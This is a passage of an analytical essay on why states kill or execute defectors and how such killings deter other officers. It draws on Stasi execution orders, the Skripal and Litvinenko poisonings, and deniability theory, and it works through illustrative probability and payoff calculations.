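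*Public signalling* is aimed at everybody. Hänni places the attacks on Litvinenko and Skripal in this category, though with some hesitation. A clearer case is the Mossad's 1965 killing in Uruguay of Herberts Cukurs, a Latvian who had helped the Nazis murder Jews in Riga. The killers left documents about his crimes and a letter in the form of a verdict, signed "Those Who Will Never Forget". The letter made the motive clear but did not identify which state, if any, had sent the killers. Hänni thinks it was also meant for Nazi fugitives, who would have understood it without explanation.

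In practice, a state cannot easily send a message to one of the three audiences without the others finding out. When a warning circulates inside a service, the next defector brings it to the adversary, and a public killing reaches everyone at once.

### Whether a secret act can carry a message

Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017) argue in *Covert Communication* that states can send signals through covert action, because local allies and strategic adversaries tend to notice it even when the public does not. These observers can find covert acts both *intelligible*, meaning that they grasp the basic message, and *credible*, meaning that they have reason to believe it. Most earlier research held that observers learn very little about a state's intentions from covert action.

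Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that covert action can show resolve because it uses resources that can't be recovered, risks a countermove by the adversary, and exposes leaders to political trouble at home. They tested the argument on declassified records of Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan during the Cold War, and found that rivals and local partners noticed the secret military aid and inferred from it how determined each superpower was.

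Arming one side in a war for years is very different from killing one person, so the evidence applies only in part. A killing costs little compared with supplying a guerrilla army, and a ruler without serious rivals at home risks little politically. The evidence about the danger of a countermove applies best, because the country where the killing takes place may expel diplomats or impose sanctions.

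The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, found the argument persuasive but incomplete. She noted that the case studies at times seem circular, since a covert intervention mainly shows that the state was willing to intervene covertly. That is a limitation if a government wants to show that it would also go to war openly. It is hardly a limitation for a state that kills defectors, because each killing shows the willingness to kill that the state wants to communicate.

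O'Rourke also asked why observers shouldn't take secrecy as a sign of weakness. A covert operation carries the same kinds of cost and risk as an open one, but less of each. O'Rourke counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and only 6 open ones. In many of the covert cases, such as Guatemala in 1954, American leaders knew that an invasion was more likely to succeed, but didn't care enough about the outcome to send troops. Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that when open action isn't practical, observers compare the covert act with diplomacy or doing nothing. This answer fits killings abroad, since no government invades a country over one defector. It works less well for an execution at home, which the state could announce. If the government hides the execution, people who find out may suspect that it feared the reaction.

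O'Rourke finally asks how an audience can tell that a covert act is a signal, when governments have many other reasons to act in secret. For a potential defector, the answer may not matter. An officer who learns that the state killed a defector has learned that it kills defectors, even if its leader acted in a rage and never thought about the effect on others. Under Bayes' rule, the weight of this evidence depends only on how likely the death would be under each kind of state.

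Governments that know about a covert act may also choose to say nothing. A review of Carson's later book *Secret Wars* for H-Diplo/ISSF describes such "open secrets", in which even enemies decline to acknowledge an intervention that is common knowledge. Carson attributes their silence to fear of escalation. The same fear could keep a host government quiet about a killing, and the killer's own service might then know more about it than the host country's voters.

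### Executions announced to one service

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, used mostly internal signalling in the 1950s. It hid the executions of its own officers from the population but described them to its staff in written orders.

Bruno Krüger was an interrogator in the Stasi's Schwerin office, where his wife Susanne was a secretary. In 1953 they fled to West Berlin and told American, British and West German agencies what they knew. Schmole and Staadt (2011), in *Abschreckungsterror* ("deterrent terror"), reconstruct what followed. The Stasi assigned about twenty officers and sixteen unofficial collaborators to the couple, and abducted Bruno in October 1954 and Susanne in March 1955. Seven weeks before their trial, the ruling party's Politburo approved a proposal to execute them. The trial took one day, 4 August 1955, and Stasi employees were the only spectators.

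The next day the head of the Stasi, Ernst Wollweber, boasted of the case to the leaders of its district offices and signed Order 224/55. In it he named the Krügers, announced their death sentences and gave the reason as treason against their comrades and the party. He promised that the Stasi would seize every other traitor too, however safe the hiding place, because "the power of the working class reaches across all borders". The order stated all four conclusions, so officers did not have to infer any of them, including that the Stasi would seize them too if they turned traitor. Wollweber instructed that every employee be shown the order and sign to confirm this.

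Outsiders learned almost nothing. After the executions in September, officials had the bodies cremated and buried anonymously, and gave the cause of death on the burial papers as heart and circulatory failure. The West Berlin police had opened missing-person inquiries. Susanne Krüger's employer told them that she had certainly not gone east of her own free will, but in July 1955 the investigating officer still reported no results. The state had placed the couple's son with a foster family loyal to it, and he did not learn what had happened to his parents until 2011.

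The Krüger order was one of a series. The journalist Karl Wilhelm Fricke, whom the Stasi had abducted from West Berlin in 1955 and imprisoned for four years, collected these orders for a talk in 1993. In *Über „Verrat“ und „Verräter“ in der DDR-Staatssicherheit*, Fricke (1994) counts at least ten full-time Stasi employees whom the state executed for attempted or completed treason. One of the earliest was Paul Rebenstock, the head of a local office. The journal Zwie-Gespräch (1994), which printed the talk, quotes the order that Wollweber issued on the day of Rebenstock's execution in March 1954. Wollweber instructed that it be made known to all staff and used as the subject of a thorough lesson. In 1960 his successor, Erich Mielke, issued a similar order about Manfred Smolka, a border police officer whom the Stasi had abducted from West Germany. According to Zwie-Gespräch, this order also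 went to all staff, and it warned that no traitor would escape, wherever they were.

Fricke thought that these death sentences were partly revenge but were also meant to deter, and cites the announcements as evidence. They are good evidence, because a leadership that only wanted revenge would have had no need to collect signatures. Fricke also argued, as Zwie-Gespräch records, that newspapers could not report the trials because news of traitors inside the Stasi would have destroyed its mystique. The state wanted its officers to know that treason was fatal without ordinary citizens learning that officers committed it.

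The orders prove that a state can tell its whole service about an execution and keep it from the victims' child for more than half a century, but none of this proves that the orders kept anyone loyal.

### The execution of Werner Teske

The evidence suggests that the last execution in East Germany was not another of these cases, although it resembles them. Werner Teske, a captain in the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch, had taken secret papers home while he considered fleeing to the West, but he never fled. He confessed to his plans after his arrest in September 1980. Lange (2021), in the biography *Der Nahschuss*, describes the offence as treason in the conditional mood. A military court nevertheless convicted him of completed espionage on 11 June 1981, and the state executed him 15 days later.

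Stasi Mediathek's *Stellungnahme zum Antrag auf Begnadigung von Werner Teske*, an archive page about the ministry's advice to refuse him mercy, says the Stasi wanted to make an example of him. It had an obvious reason to, since Werner Stiller, another officer of the same branch, had escaped to the West in 1979. But the Stasi then deleted Teske's name from all official documents and gave his wife and daughter new identities. His wife and daughter learned how he had died only after the regime fell. Even the punched card from the Stasi's own investigation department, shown in Stasi Mediathek's *Kerblochkartei der Hauptabteilung IX zu Werner Teske*, gives his sentence as life imprisonment.

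Aufbau Verlage, the publisher of Lange's book, asks why Teske's colleagues did not hear about the execution if Mielke wanted to make an example of Teske. One possible answer is Fricke's claim that in later years the leadership announced death sentences at staff conferences and party meetings, and that unit heads were supposed to pass the news on. Such announcements would leave less trace than a written order. But Fricke quotes orders only from 1954 to 1960 and names no meeting at which anyone announced Teske's death. Without evidence of such a meeting, the case is better evidence of concealment than of a warning to insiders.

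If colleagues believed that Teske was in prison for life, his execution added nothing to deterrence. Suppose officers count life imprisonment as a loss of 70 and death as a loss of 100. His colleagues would still have multiplied their chance of being caught by 70, not 100. The leadership may have had other reasons for killing him, or may have thought his disappearance was frightening enough. Mielke had in any case told the staff in general terms that treason was the gravest crime they could commit and deserved the harshest punishment.

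### The reported shooting in a Chinese courtyard

In May 2017 the *New York Times* reported that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources from late 2010 to the end of 2012, and that it had killed at least a dozen of them (the Taipei Times (2017) reprinted the article). Three former American officials said that one source was shot dead in front of his colleagues in the courtyard of a government building, as a message to others who might be working for the CIA.

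If the account is accurate, the shooting created common knowledge among those in the courtyard, because everyone saw the killing and saw that the others saw it too. Even Wollweber's order could not do this, since an officer who signed for it knew that colleagues would have to sign too but didn't see them do it. This common knowledge didn't depend on press coverage, and the outside world read about the shooting only some five years later.

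The evidence for the courtyard shooting is thin, though. The newspaper relied on anonymous current and former American officials, ten in all according to DW's *China 'killed CIA sources, crippled spying'*. Three of them described the courtyard, presumably from second-hand accounts, and their own side had just lost its network. Retellings such as Axios' *China killed or imprisoned CIA sources to stop US spying* (2017) rely on the same article and add no independent confirmation. The claim that the shooting was a message is also the officials' interpretation. The loss of the network is much better documented, but it is reasonable to stay undecided about the shooting.

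Even if the shooting happened as reported, it would have directly warned only the people who worked in that building. The CIA's other potential sources in China could have learned of it only through rumour, which might have exaggerated the story or failed to reach them.

### When telling insiders is not enough

The Stasi could rely on written orders because it had a list of the people it wanted to frighten and could make each of them sign. A state needs publicity when it has no such list, or when the people on it don't believe what the state tells them.

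In June 1955, two months before the Krügers' closed trial, East Germany tried a group of informants of RIAS, the American-run radio station in West Berlin. The historian Roger Engelmann calls it one of the most sensational and scandalous of the trials that ended in death sentences. The chief defendant, Joachim Wiebach, was executed for his contacts with the station. A publicized trial made sense because anyone in East Germany could have passed information to a radio station, so the state had to reach the whole population to deter them. It kept the Krügers' trial secret that same summer because the people it wanted to deter all worked for the Stasi.

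A state has a similar difficulty with people who have already left, such as émigrés, students abroad and former officials, because it can't address them at staff meetings. Wollweber wanted agents in West Berlin to feel that East Germany might seize them at any moment, but he couldn't circulate an order to them. They had to rely on what they could see, which was that people vanished. The Stasi had learned that Bruno Krüger met regularly with other former officers who had fled. Those officers must have noticed that he stopped coming, and could have guessed why, but they had no way of knowing that he was dead.

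A harder problem is that officers may dismiss an announced punishment as a bluff. Suppose, for illustration, that a state that really hunts defectors would announce a killing with probability 0.9, and a state that only pretends to hunt them would do so with probability 0.6. An officer who put the probability that the state hunts defectors at 0.10 would raise it to only 0.14 after an announcement. Witnesses make the punishment more believable, which may be one reason the Stasi filled the Krügers' courtroom with its own staff, who could confirm to colleagues that the couple were in custody and that the court had sentenced them to death.

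When a killing happens abroad, the most convincing witness may be the adversary. A government that hopes to recruit more defectors has reason to play down the danger to them, so if its police and judges conclude that a foreign state attacked one, officers who dismiss their own leaders' boasts may believe it. They may also discount the finding somewhat because they suspect that the adversary enjoys blaming their country. A state whose own officers don't trust its word may therefore need its enemies to expose it, which makes its threats more credible at home but harms it abroad.

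Where officers trust internal announcements, a state could in principle avoid that penalty by making a death look natural to the host country's police and telling its own service the truth. In the example above, outsiders would end up putting the probability that the state was responsible at 0.12, while insiders would be close to certain. But this works only if everyone who knows the truth keeps quiet, and those people are the ones the state suspects of wanting to defect.

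### What one person needs to know, and what a group needs to know

Someone who defects alone weighs G against p × L, so only their own beliefs affect the decision. If an officer privately concludes that the state killed a former colleague, p rises and the threat works, even if every other officer still believes the colleague died of a heart attack. The state may therefore deny the killing and still deter this officer. Private knowledge will usually be enough, because most people who plan to defect or inform can't safely confide in anyone.

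Other people's beliefs can still matter indirectly to the lone defector. A state that is not committed to retaliating has no reason to kill a defector if nobody will ever hear about it, so the officer has to ask whether news of the punishment would get back to the service. Stasi employees who had signed for the order about the Krügers knew that it would. The order had just shown them how the leadership would use the next case, so they had reason to expect that the leadership would want one.

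Common knowledge is essential when people will act only if others join them. The political scientist Michael Chwe explained public ceremonies this way in *Rational Ritual* (2001). A person deciding whether to join a protest, or to keep obeying a ruler, wants to know what others will do, and the others are wondering the same thing. Each person therefore has to receive the message and know that the rest have received it too, which people gathered in a crowd can see for themselves.

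Suppose two officers can escape only together. If both go, one of them, Anna, gains 50 but has a 30 percent chance of being punished and losing 100, so her expected gain is 20. If she commits herself and her partner backs out, the state catches her and she loses 100. The attempt is worthwhile for her only if she is at least 83 percent sure her partner will go, so she goes if she is 90 percent sure.

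Now the state kills a defector. Anna still puts her own risk at 30 percent. If her partner heard about the killing privately and she doesn't know it, she remains 90 percent sure of him and commits herself. If the news is public, she knows that he has heard it too and may be frightened. Her confidence in him falls to, say, 70 percent, and she stays. The public killing has deterred her without increasing her own fear of punishment.

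Many escapes depend on other people. When Susanne Krüger fled with her small son, a former Stasi colleague, Sylvester Murau, and his wife Anni helped her. The Stasi arrested Anni. Sylvester fled too, but the Stasi abducted him in 1955, and he was executed in May 1956. After that, anyone at the Stasi who needed help to leave also had to consider what the helper had heard about such punishments.

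## Can a state deny a killing and still deter?

The Stasi could tell its own staff that it had executed the Krügers, but a state that kills a defector abroad usually denies it to everyone, including its own officers. This looks self-defeating if the state wants to frighten people, because officers who believe the denial learn nothing about the danger of defecting. The denial also fails to protect the state from blame if foreign governments don't believe it.

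### Denials that hardly anyone believes

In 1948 the US National Security Council told the CIA to plan its secret operations so that the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" if somebody uncovered them. This became known as *plausible deniability*, and most definitions of covert action still include it.

Cormac and Aldrich argue in *Grey is the new black* (2018) that plausible deniability was flimsy even during the Cold War. American newspapers wrote about the CIA's training camps for Cuban exiles before the exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. In the 1960s, President Nasser of Egypt sent a Christmas card to the people running Britain's secret operation against Egyptian interests in Yemen.

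In cases like these, observers could tell who was responsible, but the government never said so. British officials of the 1960s distinguished between *untraceable* and *deniable* operations. An operation was untraceable if nobody would suspect Britain, or at worst nobody could prove its involvement. It was merely deniable if there was some evidence against Britain but ministers could still deny involvement in Parliament. Implausible deniability falls into the second category.

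Cormac and Aldrich think governments often benefit when people see through their denials. Israel bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria in 2007, partly as a warning to Iran, and the warning depended on nobody believing Israel's denials. Such a warning also has to reach the people it is meant to deter. British special forces secretly raided Indonesian territory in the mid-1960s, but communication within the Indonesian army was so poor that the raids failed to deter it as intended.

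Most of these examples are wars or large paramilitary operations, which are very hard to hide. A single killing can be much easier to hide, as the KGB's killing of Lev Rebet showed. A state that kills a defector therefore has more choice about how visible to be, so there is more to explain when it kills openly than when it fights a war openly.

### When officers need less proof than governments

One explanation is that some people need more certainty than others before they act. An officer and a foreign government can agree on how likely it is that a state killed a defector, and that likelihood may frighten the officer without leading the government to respond.

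Suppose, with illustrative figures, that an officer would gain 30 by defecting and lose 100 if punished. By the rule given earlier, any perceived chance of punishment above 0.3 deters this officer. The officer then hears that a defector has died abroad. If they were sure the state was responsible, they would put their own chance of being killed for defecting at 0.5, and if they were sure it wasn't, at 0.1. An officer who is 50 percent sure that the state did it takes the average, 0.3, so being more than 50 percent sure is enough to deter them.

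A foreign government has to justify its response to allies and voters. If it gains 1 by retaliating against a guilty state and loses 9 by retaliating against an innocent one, it should retaliate only when it is more than 90 percent sure the state is guilty.

| Belief that the state did it | Officer's perceived chance of punishment | Officer | Foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.22 | Defects | Does nothing |
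| 0.7 | 0.38 | Stays loyal | Does nothing |
| 0.95 | 0.48 | Stays loyal | Retaliates |

If the officer and other governments put the probability that the state was responsible at 0.7, the killing deters the officer, but the governments do not punish the state. A denial can help even if most people think it is false, because it only has to keep the governments' estimate below 0.9.

But this gap is smaller than it looks. To be deterred, an officer who would gain 45 by defecting must be about 88 percent sure that the state did it, which is nearly as sure as the government has to be. An officer who would gain more than 50 defects even if the state's guilt is certain. An ambiguous killing is therefore least likely to stop the people the state most needs to deter.

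The gap also shrinks each time the state relies on it. Suppose a killing leaves evidence that is 21 times as likely if the state is guilty as if it is innocent. A government that first put the probability of guilt at 0.10 raises it to 0.70 and holds back. Some years later another defector dies, leaving evidence of the same strength. Because of the first case, the government now starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.95, so it can punish the state for the same act it let pass before.

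Nor can the state choose the level of belief, which depends on what investigators find.

### Salisbury and Amesbury, 2018

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia, who was visiting him, collapsed in the centre of Salisbury, in southern England. Both survived after long periods of unconsciousness. A police officer, Nick Bailey, was also seriously injured. British government scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed. Laboratories working for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty banning such weapons, confirmed the identification.

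Almost four months later, in the nearby town of Amesbury, Charlie Rowley gave his partner Dawn Sturgess what he thought was a bottle of perfume, but it contained the same Novichok. Sturgess, a 44-year-old mother of three who had no connection with Skripal or Russia, collapsed on 30 June and died on 8 July. Rowley also became gravely ill but survived.

Lord Hughes, who chaired the public inquiry into Sturgess's death, published his report on 4 December 2025. He was sure that three members of the GRU, the Russian military intelligence agency where Skripal had once served, had come to Britain to kill Skripal, using the names Alexander Petrov, Ruslan Boshirov and Sergey Fedotov. Petrov and Boshirov carried out the attack and left the bottle in a public or semi-public place, where Rowley probably found it. Hughes concluded that President Putin must have authorised the operation, and that everyone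 involved was morally responsible for Sturgess's death.

Hughes writes that he is "sure" of something when the evidence meets the criminal standard of beyond reasonable doubt, and calls it "likely" when it is only more probable than not. These standards are similar to the two levels of belief in the example, where an officer may need only to think it likely that the state was responsible, while a government may want to be sure.

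Hughes also did not think the three men had acted out of a personal grudge against Skripal for betraying their service. Access to Novichok was probably tightly restricted in Russia, and junior people were unlikely to overrule a Russian president's pardon of Skripal on their own. Hughes also accepted a senior British official's evidence that the Russian state is heavily bureaucratic and that anything with international repercussions would need approval from above.

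Russia's denial did not stop other governments from blaming and punishing it for the 2018 Novichok attack in Salisbury. According to Omand, in *From Nudge to Novichok*, Britain, the United States and other NATO and EU countries publicly declared that Russian guilt was the only possible conclusion. Temple Garden Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report published* (2025) counts 153 Russian diplomats expelled from 28 countries. Omand mentions the 2006 poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko among the reasons for the allies' conclusion, so the earlier case had made it harder for Russia to deny this one.

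### Did Russia want to be blamed?

Hughes thought the attackers must have known that doctors were virtually certain to discover that somebody had used a nerve agent, once they had time to run chemical tests on the victims. He concluded that Russia was willing to accept that other countries would probably blame it.

Hughes argued that professional military agents could probably have disguised the killing as an accident easily, and that a state that only wanted revenge would have had reason to do so. He therefore judged that the attack was more than revenge and was a "public statement" to audiences in Russia and abroad that Russia would act decisively in its own interests. He saw the annexation of Crimea and the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, both in 2014, as signs that Russia had become more willing to take risks.

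Hughes's evidence that Russia was willing to be blamed is strong, but it is weaker evidence that Russia wanted to be blamed, because planners might have accepted exposure in order to use a weapon they trusted. The two attackers used false names and flew home the same day, before anyone knew whom to look for. The hospital first diagnosed opiate poisoning, and it wasn't clear until evening that the collapse might have been a deliberate attack. The attackers' precautions fit Hughes's view, because they gave the men time to escape but would have done little to protect Russia from blame once the test results came back.

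A report from Dutch military intelligence is harder to interpret. The agency said it had caught GRU officers in April 2018 trying to hack the OPCW's computers while the organisation was examining the Salisbury samples. If the report is accurate, somebody in Moscow wanted to know how much the investigators could prove. Hughes could not examine the incident and reached no firm conclusion.

Hughes also allowed that Russia may have attacked Skripal because it believed he was helping Western intelligence more than it had expected when it released him. BBC's *The Skripal poisonings* mentions that he had been talking to European intelligence services. Hughes wrote that it might have to remain uncertain whether this explained the attack or whether Russia had decided to make a show of its power.

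Many intelligence specialists think the message was mainly for other Russian officers who might be tempted to work for the West. CEPA similarly describes such killings as a signal to Russia's own services. This view is compatible with Hughes's finding, since serving officers are part of the domestic audience. But if officers had been the only audience, Russia could have killed Skripal quietly and told them internally, as the Stasi would have done. The use of a nerve agent suggests that Moscow either wanted others to notice too or doubted that its officers would believe an internal announcement.

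### What Moscow and Putin said

Petrov and Boshirov appeared on the Russian news channel RT and said they had visited Salisbury as tourists. But they had made four trips to the area around Skripal's house, each time setting off away from the city centre. Hughes called parts of their account ludicrous. He suspected that neither they nor their superiors had expected anyone to believe it, and thought it looked more like "a formal denial for public purposes".

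The Russian embassy in London put more work into its own version. Between 2019 and 2023 it published three collections of "unanswered questions", which described the attack as a British provocation meant to discredit Russia. Hughes went through the arguments one by one and was sure that British officials had not staged the attack. To stage it, they would have had to know in advance that two Russian visitors would walk into Skripal's neighbourhood on two consecutive days.

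Hughes accepted some of the embassy's smaller complaints. Boris Johnson, then British foreign secretary, had described a 2010 remark by Putin as a threat to kill traitors, and Hughes agreed with the embassy that it was not one. He also agreed in part about Russia's 2006 law on operations abroad. The law does not expressly authorise assassination, although the authorities could interpret it as allowing a strike on an individual. Accurate corrections like these make a false story more useful, because a reader who finds that one of them is right may begin to wonder about the rest. Moscow, however, dismissed Hughes's findings as "tasteless fairy tales", according to BBC's *Putin 'morally responsible for Dawn Sturgess death'*.

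Putin made the disputed remark soon after the prisoner exchange that freed Skripal. An interviewer asked whether he had ever decided to have enemies of the state assassinated abroad. He replied that the Russian special services did not use such methods, and that traitors would "kick the bucket" on their own. In October 2018, after the poisoning, he called Skripal a traitor and a "scumbag" and ridiculed the idea that Russia was involved.

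Hughes read these statements as contemptuous denials from which nobody could have predicted an attack. They are poor evidence that Putin orders killings, because a leader who despised traitors but left them alone might have said the same. But a Russian officer who agrees with Hughes could still learn more about motive from them. An officer who already believes that Russia attacked Skripal has little reason, after hearing Putin, to think the attack was over anything but betrayal.

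### Litvinenko and the poison that doctors almost missed

Alexander Litvinenko's death is harder to interpret as a state using an exotic poison to signal its responsibility. He fell ill in November 2006 after drinking tea in London with two other Russians, Andrey Lugovoy and Dmitry Kovtun, and died about three weeks later. The tea contained polonium-210, a rare radioactive substance that private killers would have had great difficulty obtaining, so its use pointed strongly to a state. But scientists identified it only hours before he died.

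If Litvinenko had died sooner, the cause might have remained a mystery. His death would still have looked suspicious, but that would have been much weaker evidence than a death that points almost only to a state. Choosing a substance that doctors took three weeks to find was therefore a large risk if the planners wanted people to recognise Russia's involvement, but sensible if they hoped nobody would ever find it.

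The Independent suggests that the killers may not have known how potent the poison was, perhaps because an attempt about two weeks earlier had failed. Lugovoy invited Litvinenko, who had just drunk the polonium, to shake hands with his eight-year-old son. Fortune's *Vladimir Putin Probably Approved Spy Murder, U.K. Court Says* (2016) reports that the two men left radioactive traces that overlapped significantly with their movements, though both deny involvement. This trail was crucial for attribution, but it looks more like carelessness than a message. It is weaker evidence about the people who supplied the poison, who may have understood it perfectly well.

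In January 2016, more than nine years after Litvinenko's death, Sir Robert Owen, a former judge, published the findings of a public inquiry into it. He concluded that the FSB had run the operation and that Putin and Nikolai Patrushev, the FSB's head at the time, had "probably approved" it, according to the BBC's *Litvinenko inquiry*. A Russian officer who needed only to think the state was more likely than not guilty could have reached that conclusion within days of the death.

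The Russian foreign ministry accused Britain of politicising a "purely criminal" case, according to The Conversation's *Russia will brush off Litvinenko accusations*. Lugovoy had been elected to the Russian parliament in 2007, and in 2015 Putin awarded him a medal for services to the country. Officers could see that being accused of killing a traitor had not harmed his career, though an innocent government might conceivably also have honoured him to show its contempt for the British accusation.

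Deterrence depends little on whether anyone meant the polonium that killed Litvinenko to be found, but the question matters for interpreting the Salisbury attack. Russian planners in 2006 could hope that British doctors would miss a rare poison. By 2018 they knew that British investigators had found one before and would be more alert to another. Hughes therefore had better grounds for thinking that Moscow expected to be blamed for Salisbury than he would have had for Litvinenko's killing.

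### A threat before the death, or approval afterwards

A state can suggest that it was behind a killing without admitting it. Maxim Kuzminov flew a Russian military helicopter to Ukraine in August 2023. That autumn, Russian state television broadcast a report in which masked men, presented as military intelligence officers, said he would not live to stand trial. In February 2024 somebody shot him dead in Spain, where he had been living under a false name.

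The broadcast alone might have been an empty threat, and the shooting might have been the result of a private quarrel. Together they are much stronger evidence of state retaliation, since few people killed in private quarrels have recently been threatened on national television. Because the threat had also explained the motive in advance, officials could deny everything after the death and still leave Russian pilots in little doubt about what had angered the state.

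If a state publicly threatens a defector, each year the defector survives suggests that the state cannot find them or has lost interest. Anyone else who wants the defector dead can also take advantage of the threat, knowing that people will blame the state.

Patrick Karegeya, a former head of Rwanda's external intelligence service, had fled to South Africa and helped to found an opposition movement. He was found dead in a Johannesburg hotel on 1 January 2014. Within two weeks President Paul Kagame told a public meeting that anyone who betrayed the country would suffer for it. He then denied in an interview that Rwanda had killed Karegeya, but said he wished it had.

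Cormac and Aldrich describe denial and acknowledgement as ends of a continuum, and Kagame's remarks fall somewhere in the middle. He gave foreign prosecutors no confession, but because he spoke of betrayal in general, Rwandan officers had little reason to think that only Karegeya's opposition work had been dangerous.

The remarks do not show that Rwanda killed Karegeya, because a president who had nothing to do with the death would also have gained by seeming pleased about it. People would then have feared him as if he had ordered it.

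### What a denial is still worth

States have several reasons not to admit a killing openly, even though an admission might seem more honest and more frightening when so many people see through the denials.

If a state admitted to a killing, a foreign court would no longer have to decide from the evidence whether it was responsible. British prosecutors have charged three men over the Salisbury attack, but the men remain in Russia, which refuses to extradite them. Russia would find it harder to dismiss the charges if it had admitted to the attack. Denial offers only limited protection, though. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for Litvinenko's killing despite Moscow's denials.

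A denial also gives other governments an excuse to do less. In February 2018 dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria, and Cormac and Aldrich think the lack of official acknowledgement helped to defuse a dangerous situation. Similarly, a president who openly claimed the right to kill on another country's territory would put that country's government under great pressure to respond, but after a denial, a government that would rather protect its trade or a peace negotiation can leave the matter to the police. This works only if the government is looking for an excuse, which Britain and its allies were not after the Salisbury poisoning.

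Denials can also create doubt among people who follow the news less closely. Cormac and Aldrich describe how Western news organisations reported Moscow's flat denials of military involvement in Ukraine despite ample evidence of it. Readers who see an accusation and a denial side by side may decide that nobody really knows. Some of those readers vote in countries that have to decide whether to join sanctions. Russian officers have other ways to judge what their state is capable of, so the same denial may reassure them much less.

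A state that denies everything may also get credit for deaths it did not cause. If Russia admitted to the killings it carried out, officers could take its silence about another death as a sign of innocence. Because it denies them all, any defector's fatal accident might be its work. Lord Carrington, Britain's foreign secretary in 1980, used a similar effect when he refused to deny that British intelligence was arming the Afghan resistance. A denial would have reduced the pressure on the Soviet Union, and Britain ended up hinting at more than it was doing.

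The same ambiguity can harm the state. Cormac and Aldrich warn that rumours about covert action are hard to control once they spread. A government may be blamed for a death that did not benefit it and that it would have preferred to prevent.

### States that really want to stay hidden

These half-hearted denials differ from what a government does when it wants to be believed. In *Cover Stories*, Joseph and Malis (2026) study governments that want to achieve something secretly, without the public or other governments finding out. Avoiding leaks is not enough, because people also reason from circumstances. If a foreign ruler whom the United States dislikes suddenly falls from power, people will suspect the CIA even without seeing any evidence.

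Joseph and Malis argue that a government can reduce this suspicion with a *cover story*. By this they mean a public action, such as economic sanctions, that gives people another way to explain the result. The government may know privately that the action is useless, as long as the audience thinks it could have worked.

Suppose people think there is a 30 percent chance that a government is secretly trying to overthrow a foreign ruler, whether or not it also acts in public. They believe the ruler would have a 10 percent chance of falling if the government did nothing, 40 percent if it used only public pressure, 60 percent if it used only secret action, and 76 percent if it used both. They also think secret action has a 20 percent chance of being exposed. The ruler falls, and no evidence of secret action comes out.

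If the government did nothing in public, the probability that it acted secretly rises to 0.67:

(0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.67

If it did apply public pressure, the probability is only 0.39:

(0.3 × 0.76 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.76 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.39

Public pressure on a ruler lowers suspicion of secret action because the pressure could explain the ruler's fall. It would not help if people thought governments nearly always combined the two, because public pressure would then be a sign of secret action.

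A cover story is most useful when secret actions are rarely exposed. If people thought a secret action had a 95 percent chance of being exposed, the lack of evidence alone would reassure them, and their suspicion would be only 0.11 even without public pressure.

Joseph and Malis's main example is the American operation that removed President Jacobo Arbenz of Guatemala in 1954. Eisenhower administration officials worried about what people would infer, so they took public measures that did little to bring Arbenz down, then drew attention to those measures to deny responsibility for the covert ones. Joseph and Malis write that observers at the time found this convincing.

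Petrov and Boshirov's claim that they were tourists, even if believed, did not explain how a Soviet-designed nerve agent had reached a retired Russian spy. The Russian embassy's theory of a British plot offered an explanation, but it required so many coincidences that it could persuade only people who already distrusted Britain.

A state that sincerely wanted to hide what it did to defectors could do so more effectively by announcing an amnesty for those who came home and secretly abducting those who refused. People abroad could then reasonably suppose that a defector who reappeared in the capital had accepted the offer. But the state's own officers might suppose so too, and conclude that a person can defect, change their mind and be forgiven.

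## What does it cost a state to be identified?

A state that hides a killing completely suffers no diplomatic damage, but it also doesn't frighten its own officers unless it tells them. The easier a killing is to trace, the more officers it frightens and the more governments it angers. The state does best by making the killing traceable only up to the point where the added diplomatic damage would outweigh the added deterrence.

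Few states can adjust visibility that finely, but three options are enough to show the trade-off. The figures are illustrative.

| The killing is | Deterrence gained | Cost with normal relations | Net | Cost with broken relations | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspected | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Acknowledged | 4 | 6 | −2 | 1 | 3 |

A state that has normal relations with other governments does best if people suspect it was responsible but can't be sure. Moving from hidden to suspected adds 3 to deterrence and 2 to the harm the state suffers. Openly admitting responsibility adds only 1 more to deterrence, because most officers have already concluded that the state did it. It adds 4 more to the harm, because other governments lose any excuse they had to do nothing.

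If other countries have already expelled the state's diplomats and stopped trading with it, they have little left to take away. The state then loses only 0.5 more by admitting the killing than by being suspected of it, and still gains 1 more in deterrence, so it does best to admit the killing.

Isolating a state leaves it with less to lose from open violence, because a government that has already expelled its diplomats can't expel them again. To deter the next killing as well, the government has to hold some penalties back or offer to lift old ones in return for restraint.

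But isolation also makes killings harder to carry out. *The Ukraine war and the shift in Russian intelligence priorities* (Riehle, 2024) finds that expulsions and arrests since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine have dismantled a large part of Russia's intelligence apparatus, especially in Europe. A state in that position has fewer people who can find a defector, even though it has less to lose from being blamed.

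Russia's recent conduct only partly fits the example. The televised threat against the pilot Maxim Kuzminov was far more open than the Salisbury attack, yet Russian officials denied killing him. Russia has kept working relations with many countries outside the West, and an admission might have damaged those relations.

### Expulsions

The most visible penalty for the Salisbury poisoning was the expulsion of 153 Russian officials from 28 countries. (Riehle (2023), in *Soviet and Russian Diplomatic Expulsions*, gives nearly 150 officials and 30 countries.) By Riehle's count, at least 79 countries publicly expelled more than 1,500 Soviet officials between 1946 and 1991, or about 33 a year. The Salisbury expulsions therefore equalled more than four years of expulsions at the average Cold War rate.

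It was also unusual for so many countries to respond to a crime committed in one of them. Most Cold War expulsions were for espionage, and normally only the country that had caught the spy expelled anyone. Riehle found one Cold War exception, in 1983, when France expelled 47 Soviet officers whom a KGB source, Vladimir Vetrov, had identified, and nine other countries then expelled nearly 150 more.

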